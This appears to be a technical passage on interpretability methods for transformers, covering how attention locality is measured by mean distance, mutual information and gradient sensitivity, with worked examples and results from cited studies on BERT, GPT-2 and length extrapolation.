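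A head that spreads its attention evenly over a long text has a mean distance of about one third of the text length in a two-way model and one quarter in a causal one. A head that always attends to the first token has a mean distance of one half. A mixture of attention patterns can therefore have nearly the same mean distance as even attention by chance. *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction* (Wei, 2026) reports values of 0.28 to 0.38 in a two-layer transformer trained to recognise valid arithmetic expressions. These are around the one third expected from even attention, but the heads put almost all their weight on a few tokens near the start.

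In *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol*, Santiago Toledo and Martínez (2026) leave out the class token, which has no position in the image, and rescale the remaining weights to sum to 1. They divide distances by the diagonal of the patch grid. A head that attends only to the query patch scores 0, and one that attends evenly to all patches on their eight-by-eight grid scores about 0.42.

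They used the measure to compare ways of training a small model on the same images. The most local head had a mean distance of 0.316 with simple cropping and flipping, and 0.008 with a newer training recipe. The difference came mainly from CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one image into another. That distance was at most 0.024 in every version trained with CutMix and above 0.21 in every version trained without it. The architecture was the same throughout, so how local a head becomes depends on the training task as well as on the design.

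The head with the lowest distance, 0.008, counts as "local" but collects almost nothing from neighbouring patches. Adjacent patches are one step apart and the diagonal is 9.9 steps, so at least 92% of the head's attention stays on the query patch itself. Santiago Toledo and Martínez add the entropy of the weights, which separates a head focused on one patch from a head that spreads its attention over many nearby ones.

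Information can still travel far over several layers when each head has a short mean attention distance. *Beyond Head Importance* (2026) ranked the heads of a video transformer by mean attention distance and kept either the half with the shortest distances or the half with the longest. In early layers, changing the input affected distant positions more when the long-distance half was kept. In deeper layers, the effect gradually became larger with the short-distance half.

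### Mutual information

Yu, Franzen and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation Facilitates Model Understanding*, measure locality in vision transformers without using distance at all. They compare each row of attention weights with the average row. For one head and one image,

$$I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} a_{ij}\,\log\frac{a_{ij}}{\bar a_j}$$

where $\bar a_j$ is the average attention that position $j$ receives over all query positions. This is the mutual information between the query position and the position that receives attention. It is zero if every query position distributes its attention in the same way, and high if the target moves with the query, as it does in a head that attends to its neighbours.

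By this measure, attention became less local in the deeper layers of models trained to produce similar representations for different views of the same image. In a model trained to reconstruct hidden patches, attention became local in the middle layers and stayed local through the last layer.

The formula doesn't include distance, so a head that always attends to the token ten positions back scores as highly as one that always attends to the previous token, because both targets move with the query. The following invented heads, with two-way attention over a text of 100 tokens and a five-token window, show how the rankings can differ. The values ignore small effects near the ends of the text.

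| Where the head attends | Attention-bias score | Mean distance | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly to all tokens | 1 | 33 | 0 |
| Evenly to the five nearest tokens | 20 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| 70% to the previous token, 30% to the first | 14 | 16 | 3.2 |
| Only to the token ten positions back | 0 | 10 | 4.6 |
| Only to the first token | 0 | 50 | 0 |

The attention-bias score rates the head with 70% of its attention on the previous token as strongly local and the head that attends ten positions back as not local at all. Mean distance reverses their order because the first head's other 30% falls on a token so far away that its average distance exceeds ten. Mutual information ranks the ten-back head above every other head in the table. It also can't distinguish even attention from a fixed preference for the first token, while mean distance clearly can.

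The choice of measure should depend on the question. The attention-bias score and the local share suit questions about a particular window. Mean distance suits comparisons without a natural cutoff, provided that tokens such as the first one don't dominate the average. Mutual information detects whether attention follows the query position, but a distance measure is also needed to show that the attended token is nearby.

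Mutual information also needs a new baseline in causal models. The mask lets later positions see more tokens, so the rows differ even when every position attends evenly to the tokens it can see. In a long text, a head that attends this way scores about 0.58 instead of 0 (in natural-log units, as in the table). Yu and colleagues studied vision transformers, which have no mask, so their results are unaffected.

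### Why GPT-2's first layer favours close tokens

None of these measures explains why a head prefers nearby tokens. Yu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.70 between their locality measure and the amount of information about absolute position in a layer's keys and queries. They regard that information as the cause, because the layer computes attention weights from keys and queries. But a head could use the same information just as well to attend to distant tokens, so an explanation also has to include which positions the head's matrices favour.

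Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, did this for the first layer of the smallest GPT-2 model, using only its learned weights. GPT-2 adds a learned position vector $p_i$ to each token's vector $e_i$. Apart from the division by $\sqrt{d}$ and a constant that the softmax cancels, a head's raw score is

$$\frac{(e_i + p_i)\,M\,(e_j + p_j)^\top}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j} + \frac{b\,(e_j + p_j)^\top}{\sigma_j}$$

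Here $M$ combines the head's query and key matrices, $b$ comes from a constant that the model adds to every query, and the $\sigma$ factors normalise the vectors. Multiplying out the brackets gives six terms, two of which involve only positions.

The term $b\,p_j^\top/\sigma_j$ rises almost linearly with $j$, so it favours late positions wherever the query is. The causal mask turns this into a preference for close tokens, because the latest visible positions are also the nearest. The result resembles ALiBi's distance penalty, except that GPT-2 learned it during training. In a model without this mask, the same term would draw attention towards the end of the text.

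The term $p_i M p_j^\top/(\sigma_i\sigma_j)$ compares the two positions. It rises and falls in waves and is also high near the query position. After the softmax, the sum of the two terms concentrates attention on nearby tokens, and the waves almost disappear.

Kamoda and colleagues checked this prediction against GPT-2's actual attention at position 500 in ordinary web text. Head 7 gave most weight to the nearest tokens, much as predicted. Head 1 attended mainly to the current token, because its term comparing the two tokens' vectors is largest when the tokens are identical. That term ranged from about −47 to 127, while the term comparing positions ranged from about −40 to 0, so content outweighed position.

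In head 7, the token comparison instead favours pairs that form a word or name. With "iens" as the current token, the highest-scoring partner in the vocabulary was "sap", which completes "sapiens". Kamoda and colleagues see both preferences as part of how the model reassembles words that the tokenizer has split. The position terms would favour close tokens even in a random list of words, but the token comparison does so only when matching pieces are adjacent.

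The decomposition depends on features that many newer models lack. Llama 3, for example, doesn't add a constant to its queries, so the linear term doesn't exist. It also uses rotary encoding, which doesn't add position vectors to the tokens.

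## Measuring gradient sensitivity within one layer

An attention weight is a token's share of a head's average, but it doesn't measure how much the average would change if the token's vector changed. The change also depends on the token's value vector and on whether changing the token's vector would alter the weights themselves. A gradient across a single layer includes all these effects.

### The sensitivity matrix

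Let $x_j$ be the hidden state that enters a layer's attention block at position $j$, and $y_i$ the block's output at position $i$, with all heads combined. For each layer, Pande and colleagues compute a square matrix with one row and one column per token:

$$\beta_{ij} = \left\lVert \frac{\partial y_i}{\partial x_j} \right\rVert$$

The derivative inside the norm is a matrix with one number for each pair of an output entry and an input entry. In the base version of BERT, where hidden states have 768 entries, the matrix contains 768 × 768 numbers. The norm reduces them to one number, so row $i$ of $\beta$ lists how strongly output $i$ responds to each token.

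Suppose the row for "are" in "The keys to the cabinet are rusty" reads 0.1, 0.5, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 1.2 and 0.4. As before, the last four tokens are local, and they average 0.6. The one syntactic token, "keys", has 0.5, and the two unrelated tokens average 0.1. Averaging each of these figures over all rows gives $\gamma_{\text{local}}$, $\gamma_{\text{syntactic}}$ and $\gamma_{\text{unrelated}}$.

Pande and colleagues calculated the three averages for 100 random test sentences from each of four tasks in GLUE, a collection of English language-understanding tests. The tasks were detecting duplicate questions, classifying sentiment, recognising paraphrases and deciding whether a sentence answers a question. In all four, average sensitivity was highest for local tokens, lower for syntactic tokens and negligible for unrelated tokens.

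Some tokens have no grammatical partner outside the window, so their syntactic set is empty and the inner average is undefined. If someone repeating the comparison enters zero for these tokens, and they make up half of the rows, $\gamma_{\text{syntactic}}$ comes out at half its proper value. Leaving those rows out of the syntactic average avoids the problem.

### The value path and the key path

The derivative of a single head's output shows what these numbers measure. Let $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ be the matrices that produce the head's queries, keys and values, and let $o_i$ be its output at position $i$. A small change in the hidden state at another position $j$ can affect $o_i$ in two ways.

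Along the value path, the token's value changes while the attention weights stay fixed. The head multiplies this value by $a_{ij}$, so the path contributes $a_{ij} W_V$ to the derivative.

Along the key path, the token's key changes, and with it the raw score $s_{ij}$. The gradient of the score is $W_K^\top q_i / \sqrt{d}$. If the score rises by a small amount $\delta$, the softmax raises $a_{ij}$ by $a_{ij}(1 - a_{ij})\,\delta$ and lowers every other weight $a_{ik}$ by $a_{ik}a_{ij}\,\delta$. The output therefore changes by

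$$\delta\, a_{ij}\Big(v_j - \sum_k a_{ik}v_k\Big) = \delta\, a_{ij}\,(v_j - o_i)$$

The two paths together give

$$\frac{\partial o_i}{\partial x_j} = a_{ij}\left[\,W_V + \frac{(v_j - o_i)(W_K^\top q_i)^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\,\right]$$

Do and Thai (2026) derive the same split in *A Mixture-Gated Theory of Anisotropic Representation Dynamics in Transformers* and call its two parts value transport and key gating.

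The key path contributes nothing when $v_j$ equals $o_i$, because giving more weight to a value that matches the current average doesn't change the average. In the toy version of "The keys to the cabinet", the sensitivity of 0.18 to the plural evidence of "keys" was a value-path effect, and the sensitivity of 0.60 to its raw score was a key-path effect. The evidence and the score were separate inputs there, but in a real model one hidden state feeds both paths, so the two effects add and can partly cancel.

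In an example with single numbers instead of vectors, three tokens have attention weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and values of 1, 2 and 10. $W_V$ is 1 and the key-path factor, $W_K q_i/\sqrt{d}$, is 0.5. The output is 0.7 + 0.4 + 1.0 = 2.1.

| Attention weight | Value | Value path | Key path | Derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.70 | −0.385 | 0.315 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.20 | −0.010 | 0.190 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.395 | 0.495 |

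The token with the least attention has the largest derivative. Its value is far above the average, so a little more weight on it would raise the output considerably. For the token with a weight of 0.7, the paths have opposite effects on the output, because raising its vector raises its value but also puts more weight on that value, which is below average.

Both paths include the factor $a_{ij}$, so a token's sensitivity is its attention weight multiplied by a gain, which is 0.45, 0.95 and 4.95 for the three tokens above. If every token had the same gain, the local share of a head's gradient would equal the local share of its attention. A head that attends mostly to nearby tokens will usually be most sensitive to them as well, unless distant tokens have much larger gains. The gradient result of Pande and colleagues therefore does not independently confirm their finding that many heads favour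 close tokens.

Attention scores and gradient sensitivity agree fully when the head puts all its weight on one token. The output then equals that token's value, and the gradient through the keys vanishes because the softmax is saturated. Only $a_{ij}W_V$ remains in the derivative, so sensitivity is proportional to attention. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) proves that the derivative approaches this form when all the input vectors grow very large.

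How much the key path counts depends on the norm, which Pande and colleagues don't specify. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, while the spectral norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch an input change. The value path can pass on changes in many directions, but the key path responds to only one direction of the input and moves the output in only one direction.

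Suppose $W_V$ leaves 64 entries unchanged, and the key path adds a term of size 4 whose input and output directions are at right angles. This raises the Frobenius norm by 12%, from 8 to 8.9, but raises the spectral norm from 1 to 4.2. Tokens with a strong key path therefore stand out much more under the spectral norm than under the Frobenius norm.

### The query position's own token

When $j = i$, the changed hidden state also produces the query. A change in the query alters the raw scores of all the visible tokens at once, which adds a third term to the derivative:

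$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \sum_k a_{ik}\,(v_k - o_i)\,k_k^\top W_Q$$

This term doesn't include the factor $a_{ii}$. A head can give its own token no attention and still be very sensitive to it, because that token determines where the attention goes. The term depends on how much the attended tokens differ from one another. It is zero if they are all identical or if one of them receives all the attention. Otherwise it can be arbitrarily large. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) shows this by setting one token's vector to zero, which makes the output's sensitivity to that token grow with the variance of the others.

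Suppose that the token with a weight of 0.7 in the example is the query position's own, that the one with 0.2 is its neighbour and that the one with 0.1 is far away. The hidden states are 1, 2 and 10, the same as the values, and a distance penalty in the raw scores keeps the last weight low. A unit rise in the own token's hidden state raises the three raw scores by 0.5, 1 and 5 through the query, so the query term is

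$$0.7(-1.1)(0.5) + 0.2(-0.1)(1) + 0.1(7.9)(5) = 3.545$$

The own token's derivative rises from 0.315 to 3.86. If the own token and its neighbour count as local, the local share depends heavily on how the calculation treats the own token:

| What the calculation includes | Local share |
|---|---|
| Attention weights | 90% |
| Full derivatives | 89% |
| Derivatives without the query term | 51% |
| Derivatives of the other two tokens only | 28% |

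The full derivatives make the head look almost entirely local because they include a large query term. That term is large only because the distant token has such a different value. Changing the nearby token would change how much the head takes from the distant one, but the measure counts this as sensitivity to the nearby token.

Pande and colleagues include each token in its own local set, but never in its syntactic or unrelated set. In the row for "are" above, leaving out "are" lowers the local average from 0.6 to 0.4, which is below the 0.5 for "keys". Including the token itself may therefore partly explain their finding that local tokens matter more than syntactic ones. It can't explain the gap between syntactic and unrelated tokens, because neither of those sets contains the token itself.

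Measurements of whole language models suggest that the effect could be substantial. Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, found that the own token typically held between 22% and 48% of the total sensitivity of a prediction, depending on the model. These figures include the residual connections, which the layer-level measure leaves out, so they don't transfer directly to BERT's attention blocks. But they do show that one token can greatly change an average. Suppose the own token holds 35% of the total in a 20-token sentence and the other 19 tokens share the rest equally. The average over a five-token window that includes the own token is then 2.8 times the average outside it, even though each neighbour holds the same share as each distant token.

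Do and Thai found evidence that the query term matters in trained models. They looked for small changes to a prompt's final token that the attention sublayer would shrink if the attention weights stayed fixed, but enlarges when the weights respond to the change. In GPT-2, Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, the query path alone was enough to cause this reversal in 80–90% of the cases they found, and the key path alone was not. They used two prompts per model and sampled directions at random, so the percentages are rough.

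The simplest remedy is to average the local set over the neighbours only.

### Several heads

A layer multiplies the output of each head $h$ by a matrix $W_O^{h}$ and adds up the results, so the layer's derivative is the sum of the heads' derivatives:

$$\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial x_j} = \sum_h W_O^{h}\,\frac{\partial o_i^{h}}{\partial x_j}$$

The norm comes after the sum over heads, so heads can cancel each other out. Even when they don't, a token gets a higher score if one head responds to it strongly than if several respond weakly. Suppose one token gets a contribution of norm 1 from one head, and another gets a contribution of norm 0.25 from each of four heads. If those four contributions are at right angles, the second token's score is only 0.5, although the norms of the individual contributions add up to 1 for both tokens.

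Maiorca and colleagues measured this in four trained language models with 0.4 to 1.3 billion parameters. The norm of the combined derivative was 22–45% of the sum of the heads' separate norms. That is at most 14% below what heads writing at right angles to each other would produce, so there was little systematic cancellation. Ranking the input tokens by the norm of the sum also gave nearly the same order as ranking them by the sum of the norms, with a correlation of at least 0.95.

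Their figures also suggest that the key path matters more in OPT-1.3B than in Qwen2.5-0.5B. Adding the key path to the value path raised the ratio of the combined norm to the summed norms from 28% to 46% in OPT, but barely changed it in Qwen. In OPT, the ratio expected if the heads were at right angles rose almost as much, which happens when a few heads dominate the total. A measure based only on attention weights and value vectors would therefore miss more in OPT than in Qwen.

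Rotary position encoding changes the formulas slightly because the key path then uses a query rotated according to the distance between the tokens. Do and Thai show that the split into value, key and query terms still holds.

### Layer normalisation

Many current models normalise each hidden state just before attention. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma_j$ and then multiplies each entry by a learned factor. The derivative with respect to the original hidden state has to pass through this step, so it includes the extra factor

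$$\frac{\operatorname{diag}(g)}{\sigma_j}\left(I - \frac{\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top}{n} - \frac{z_j z_j^\top}{n}\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of entries, $g$ holds the learned factors and $z_j$ is the vector after the division by $\sigma_j$. The bracket removes two kinds of change that normalisation cancels: adding the same number to every entry, and stretching the centred vector.

For measuring locality, the division by $\sigma_j$ matters more. Suppose two tokens have the same attention weight and the same gain, but the entries of one hidden state vary ten times as much as those of the other. The sensitivity to the smaller hidden state is then ten times as large and accounts for 91% of the total, even though the head receives two normalised vectors of similar size and responds equally to both. If large hidden states are more common at certain positions, such as the start of a text, the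 local share will reflect that as well as what the heads do.

Comparing raw sensitivities between layers is also unreliable. Kan, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* that hidden states can grow exponentially from layer to layer in models that normalise only the input of each block. Later layers can therefore have smaller derivatives even if their heads respond just as strongly to the normalised vectors. Some newer models, including Gemma 3, also normalise each block's output, which limits the growth to a linear rate. Normalising the output divides all the sensitivities in a row by the same number, so the division doesn't affect the local share.

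Differentiating with respect to the normalised vectors removes the scale problem at the input. Pande and colleagues didn't need this correction because BERT normalises hidden states at the end of each block, so the vectors entering attention are already on a common scale.

### What the measure leaves out

The measure leaves out the residual connection. Including it would add an identity matrix to the derivative with respect to the token's own input, but the derivatives for the other tokens, and comparisons among them, would stay the same. A 768 × 768 identity matrix has a Frobenius norm of about 28, so the local average could rise sharply without any change in what the heads do.

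The measure also ignores the feed-forward network and later layers, which may amplify one change and suppress another.

The hidden states that enter an upper layer already mix information from several tokens, so a model can show high local sensitivity at every layer and still depend strongly on distant words. Sensitivity within one layer shows which positions that layer takes information from, but not which words the prediction depends on.

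### Computing the matrix

Automatic differentiation, which is built into the standard machine-learning libraries, can compute the matrix without any formulas. A backward pass gives the gradient of one number with respect to all the inputs, so the calculation proceeds one output entry at a time:

1. Run the model with dropout (the random switching-off of units during training) disabled, and save the hidden states that enter the attention block.
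2. Treat the saved vectors as new inputs and run only the attention block on them. This keeps earlier layers out of the derivative.
3. Choose an output position and one entry of its vector, and compute that entry's gradient with respect to every input token.
4. Repeat for the remaining entries. For each input token, add up the squared derivatives and take the square root, which gives one row of $\beta$ in the Frobenius norm.
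5. Repeat for the other output positions.

For a 50-token sentence in BERT, this takes 50 × 768 = 38,400 backward passes per layer, or about 461,000 for all 12 layers. Each pass covers only one attention block, and libraries can process many passes in parallel. Each layer has about 1.5 billion derivatives, which would take up about 6 GB at 32-bit precision, so it is better to store only the running sums of their squares.

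Hutchinson's estimator reduces the cost considerably. It replaces the individual entries with random combinations of them. Draw a vector $r$ of independent standard normal numbers and compute the gradient of $r \cdot y_i$ with respect to each $x_j$. On average, the squared length of that gradient equals the squared Frobenius norm:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\left\lVert \left(\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial x_j}\right)^{\!\top} r \,\right\rVert^2 = \beta_{ij}^2$$

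A single backward pass gives an estimate for every input token. Maiorca and colleagues used eight random vectors per output position in one of their whole-model comparisons. With eight vectors, the 50-token sentence takes 400 passes per layer instead of 38,400. The estimates are noisiest when one direction dominates the derivative, as it does when the key path is strong. In the extreme case, the standard error of $\beta_{ij}^2$ with eight vectors is 50%. Averaging over many tokens and sentences reduces this error, but estimating a single cell of the matrix accurately takes more random vectors.

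For one head and any token other than the query position's own, the exact Frobenius norm needs no backward pass at all. With $u = v_j - o_i$ and $w = W_K^\top q_i/\sqrt{d}$, it follows from quantities that the model computes anyway:

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial o_i}{\partial x_j} \right\rVert^2 = a_{ij}^2\left(\lVert W_V\rVert^2 + 2\,u^\top W_V\, w + \lVert u\rVert^2\lVert w\rVert^2\right)$$

For the token with weight 0.7 in the scalar example, $u$ is −1.1 and $w$ is 0.5. The bracket is 1 − 1.1 + 0.3025 = 0.2025, its square root is 0.45, and multiplying by 0.7 gives 0.315, as before. For a layer with several heads, the calculation also includes the products of different heads' derivatives. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) gives the derivative of self-attention for all tokens at once in matrix form.

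The formula is worth checking against automatic differentiation on a short input, as Do and Thai did with theirs. Heads without rotary encoding also allow a quick test. If the query term is left out, the derivatives for all visible tokens must add up to $W_V$, because moving every token by the same amount shifts all the raw scores equally and leaves the weights unchanged. In the scalar example, 0.315 + 0.19 + 0.495 = 1.

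## Measuring gradient sensitivity through the whole model

To find out which words a prediction depends on, the derivative has to run through several layers at once. The chain rule adds up the effects along every route from the starting vector to the chosen output, including the residual connections and feed-forward networks that the single-layer measure leaves out. The result depends on where the derivative begins and ends, and three published methods make different choices:

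| Method | Output | Vectors that change | What receives a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Token Attribution | A hidden state at a chosen layer | Input embeddings | Input tokens |
| Cumulative normalised gradient | The next-token prediction | Input embeddings | Input tokens |
| Layer conductance | The next-token logit | Hidden states at a chosen layer | Positions at that layer |

An input embedding is the vector that a token has before the first layer.

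### From the input to a hidden state

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, introduced Hidden Token Attribution to measure how strongly layers mix tokens. For the hidden state $e_j^l$ at position $j$ after layer $l$, the share of input token $i$ is

$$c_{ij}^{l} = \frac{\lVert \partial e_j^l / \partial x_i \rVert}{\sum_k \lVert \partial e_j^l / \partial x_k \rVert}$$

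The calculation has four steps:

1. Run the model from the input embeddings up to layer $l$.
2. Choose a position and compute the derivative of its hidden state with respect to every input embedding.
3. Take the norm of each derivative and divide it by the sum of all the norms, so that the shares add up to 1.
4. Repeat for the other positions and layers, then summarise the shares by distance.

As in the single-layer case, an exact calculation for BERT takes 768 backward passes per position and layer, and Hutchinson's estimator reduces the cost.

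Brunner and colleagues applied the method to BERT without any task-specific training. Their texts were 408 sentence pairs from a paraphrase test, with 58 tokens per pair on average. They recorded the median share of each position's own input token, and how often some other token had a larger share:

| Layer | Own token's median share | Positions where another token had a larger share |
|---|---|---|
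| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 (last) | 10.7% | 30% |

In a 58-token text, an even split would give each token 1.7%, so a position's own token still has about six times that share after the last layer. These figures also depend on text length. Own-token shares were slightly higher on a set of sentences averaging 11 tokens, because the total was split among fewer tokens.

A token can be easy to recover from its hidden state even when that state also responds to many other tokens, so a share of 10.7% doesn't mean that the state has lost most of the information about its own token. Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map to turn last-layer hidden states back into input embeddings, then looked up the closest token in the same text. This identified the right token 93% of the time.

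Mixing increases with depth because every layer adds routes by which one token can affect another. *Transformers need glasses!* (2024) bounds the size of the derivative of the last hidden state with respect to an input token. The bound sums over all routes from the token to that state, weighting each route by the attention along it. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) extends this analysis to several heads and measures mixing by the norm of the same kind of derivative. It argues that attention sinks limit mixing, because attention to a sink passes on less of any change in the other tokens.

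In BERT, the closest neighbours had the largest shares of any context tokens at every depth, although the shares of distant tokens grew in later layers. Brunner and colleagues plotted this result in a way that can make the growth look much larger than it is. They rescaled each group of distances so that its values across all layers add up to 1, which shows the layer in which a group peaks but hides how the groups compare. Suppose the nearest neighbour has shares of 8%, 5% and 3% across three layers, and a distant token has 0.2%, 0.4% and 0.6%. After rescaling, the last layer shows 19% for the neighbour and 50% for the distant token, even though the neighbour's actual share is five times as large.

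As with attention, a high average for each neighbour doesn't mean that nearby tokens hold most of the total.

Averaging over positions can hide an exception that matters for the prediction. BERT adds a special token at the start of its input, and classifiers built on BERT read their answer from that position. The token's hidden state drew mostly on tokens around the boundary between the two sentences, about 30 positions away. Brunner and colleagues connect this with BERT's training, which used the same position to predict whether one sentence followed another. This distant source would barely affect a locality score averaged over all 58 positions, although the classifier depends directly on it.

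The tokens that influenced a word's hidden state also changed with depth. In one sentence pair, the first sentence said that a business "doesn't fit the company's long-term growth strategy". The hidden state for "fit" depended mainly on neighbouring tokens in early layers. In later layers, it depended on "strategy" and on the word "fit" in the second sentence.

### From the input to the prediction

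Hidden Token Attribution stops at a hidden state, whose entries may have little effect on the final answer. Chi, Rudnicky and colleagues (2022), in *Dissecting Transformer Length Extrapolation via The Lens of Receptive Field Analysis*, instead start from the prediction of the next token. With $g_m$ as the gradient of that prediction with respect to the $m$-th input embedding, they compute

$$s_m = \frac{\lVert g_m \rVert}{\sum_{n=1}^{T} \lVert g_n \rVert}, \qquad c_m = \sum_{n=m}^{T} s_n$$

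The values $s_m$ form the gradient profile, which takes only one backward pass because the output is a single number. Adding them up from the latest token backwards gives the cumulative normalised gradient $c_m$, which is the share held by token $m$ and everything after it. The empirical receptive field is the smallest number of latest tokens that together hold more than 99%:

$$\text{ERF} = \min\{\,n : c_{T-n+1} > 0.99\,\}$$

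For example, if the latest five tokens hold 50%, 30%, 12%, 7.5% and 0.5%, the field is four tokens. The paper's formula takes the minimum over positions $m$, which would always pick the first token of the text, but its reported values follow the definition above.

Chi and colleagues wanted to know why some language models cope with texts longer than those they saw in training. They trained 12-layer models on texts of 512 tokens, using a different attention window for each. They then measured perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss, so lower values are better. The models predicted the same 1,000 tokens from scientific papers each time, with varying amounts of preceding text:

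| Attention window | Empirical receptive field | Perplexity, 512 tokens | Perplexity, 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | under 512 | 8.27 | 8.27 |
| 80 | under 512 | 7.28 | 7.29 |
| 100 | under 512 | 7.04 | 7.03 |
| 120 | 768 | 6.77 | 8.90 |
| 160 | 1,024 | 6.41 | 67.5 |
| 320 | 1,536 | 6.04 | 202 |

Models with windows of up to 100 tokens kept their perplexity stable on longer texts, but models with wider windows did not. Twelve layers with a window of 100 could in principle pass information across 1,200 tokens, but the model's empirical receptive field stayed below 512. Chi and colleagues conclude that a model can handle longer texts if its training texts were long enough to cover its empirical receptive field.

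They tested this explanation by training the model with a window of 160 on texts of 1,024 tokens. Its perplexity stayed at 6.2 for texts of 2,048 to 8,192 tokens. This fits the explanation, although longer training texts could also help for other reasons. The wide fields in the table are harder to interpret because they come from texts of 2,048 tokens, on which the models with wider windows were already failing. Their width could be partly a symptom of that failure.

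A model can have a receptive field wider than its training texts and still predict well on longer texts. Chi and colleagues also designed a position encoding called Sandwich, whose distance penalty rises quickly at first and then levels off, roughly like a logarithm. In a model with this encoding, also trained on 512 tokens, the most recent 512 tokens accounted for only about 60% of the gradient. Yet its perplexity improved from 5.27 at 512 tokens to 5.02 at 2,048. Chi and colleagues suggest that the nearly constant penalty at long range lets the model average over many distant tokens, which it had already learned to do within the length of its training texts.

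The full profile can also reveal problems that don't show up in the receptive field. In a model with the original sine-and-cosine encoding, trained on sequences of 512 tokens, the cumulative gradient jumped at the 512th token when the model predicted the 2,048th. When the training sequences were 128 tokens long, the jump was at the 128th. The model had apparently become tied to the last position in its training sequences.

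Content can distort a gradient profile if certain kinds of words tend to occur at certain positions. In *Masks Can Be Distracting*, Piskorz, Pinneri and colleagues (2025) reduced this problem by putting the same prompt examples in 30 random orders and taking the gradient of the predicted answer's logit each time. Each prompt contained 10 examples of a task, such as picking the adjective from three words, and 40 examples of an unrelated task. The researchers compared two standard language models with two diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens and have no causal mask.

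All four models had U-shaped profiles, with high sensitivity near the start of the prompt and the highest near the question. But a high gradient near the start didn't mean the diffusion models used that text well. When Piskorz and colleagues moved the 10 useful examples as a block, the diffusion models' accuracy was highest with the block next to the question and fell steadily as it moved away, with no comparable gain from placing it at the start.

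### How the cut-off changes the receptive field

The 99% cut-off makes the empirical receptive field very sensitive to small amounts of distant gradient. Consider a profile in which the latest token holds half of the gradient and each earlier token holds half as much as the one after it. After $n$ tokens, the total is $1 - 2^{-n}$, which passes 99% at seven tokens. Now give this pattern 95% of the gradient and spread the remaining 5% evenly over a text of 2,048 tokens:

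| Cut-off | Halving profile | With 5% spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 tokens | 5 tokens |
| 95% | 5 tokens | 12 tokens |
| 99% | 7 tokens | 1,639 tokens |

The nearby tokens supply at most 95% of the gradient, so reaching 99% takes another 4% from the part spread evenly across the text. Because each distant token holds only 0.0024% of the gradient, that 4% requires about 1,639 tokens, or four fifths of the text.

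In general, if a share $\varepsilon$ of more than 1% is spread evenly over $T$ tokens and the rest lies very close to the prediction, the 99% field is about

$$T\left(1 - \frac{0.01}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

The field therefore grows in proportion to the text's length for a fixed $\varepsilon$. The change near 1% is especially abrupt. In the 2,048-token example, spreading 0.9% evenly gives a field of 10 tokens, and spreading 1.1% gives 187. A difference of 0.2 percentage points, which could easily come from noise, makes the field about 19 times as large.

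Real profiles can have such a flat part. In *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) averaged gradient norms by distance over long documents in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Sensitivity was still substantial between 512 and 2,048 tokens back, then levelled off without reaching zero.

They give three possible reasons for this remaining sensitivity: limited numerical precision, imperfect training, and the broad information about topic and style that distant text still carries. Averaging gradient norms also prevents random effects from cancelling. If a token's gradient is +1 in one text and −1 in another, the average gradient is 0, but the average norm is 1.

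Qiao and colleagues use the level at 4,096 tokens as a baseline and treat anything at or below it as having no usable signal. Subtracting a baseline before calculating the shares would bring the receptive field in the example back to seven tokens, though it would also remove any weak but real dependence on topic and style.

Their choice of output is a more serious limitation. They differentiate the sum of the logits of all vocabulary tokens, averaged over the last 20 positions. Like a single logit, this sum can change while the probabilities stay the same. And raising the logit of "are" by 1 while lowering that of "is" by 1 changes the prediction without changing the sum. The profile is therefore only indirect evidence about what the prediction depends on, and the gradient of the loss would be a more direct measure.

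In models that combine sliding-window and full-attention layers, the full-attention layers were slower to learn to retrieve distant information when the windows covered 2,048 tokens than when they covered 128 or 512. Qiao and colleagues used the profile to help explain this result. If a 2,048-token window already contains most of what helps to predict the next token, training puts less pressure on the full-attention layers to attend to more distant tokens. Their other evidence for this explanation, including the retrieval heads' weights and gradients during training, doesn't depend on the profile.

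A cut-off can also hide large differences between models. Chi and colleagues measured ALiBi with its standard slopes and with slopes 64 times smaller. Both models had a receptive field of 2,048 tokens, the full length of the text. But between 512 and 2,048 tokens, the standard model's perplexity rose from 5.57 to 5.94, while the other's rose from 5.70 to 94.4. The receptive field didn't reflect this difference because it had reached its maximum for both models.

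Plotting the whole cumulative curve avoids these problems. If there is only room for a few numbers, the fields at 50%, 90% and 99% together show whether the result depends mainly on the distant part of the profile. The text length should appear with them, because an even profile has a 99% field of about 99% of the text, whatever its length.

### From a layer to the prediction

Layer conductance starts from the hidden states partway through the model and measures how much each position contributes to the prediction from there on. It builds on integrated gradients, a method for dividing a change in output among the inputs. An ordinary gradient describes only a tiny change around the actual input. Integrated gradients instead follow the output as the input moves gradually from a baseline, such as a vector of zeros, to its actual value. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important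 Is a Neuron?*, write the contribution of input entry $x_i$, with baseline $x'_i$, as

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The contributions of all the entries add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, the output for the actual input minus the output for the baseline. This property is called completeness.

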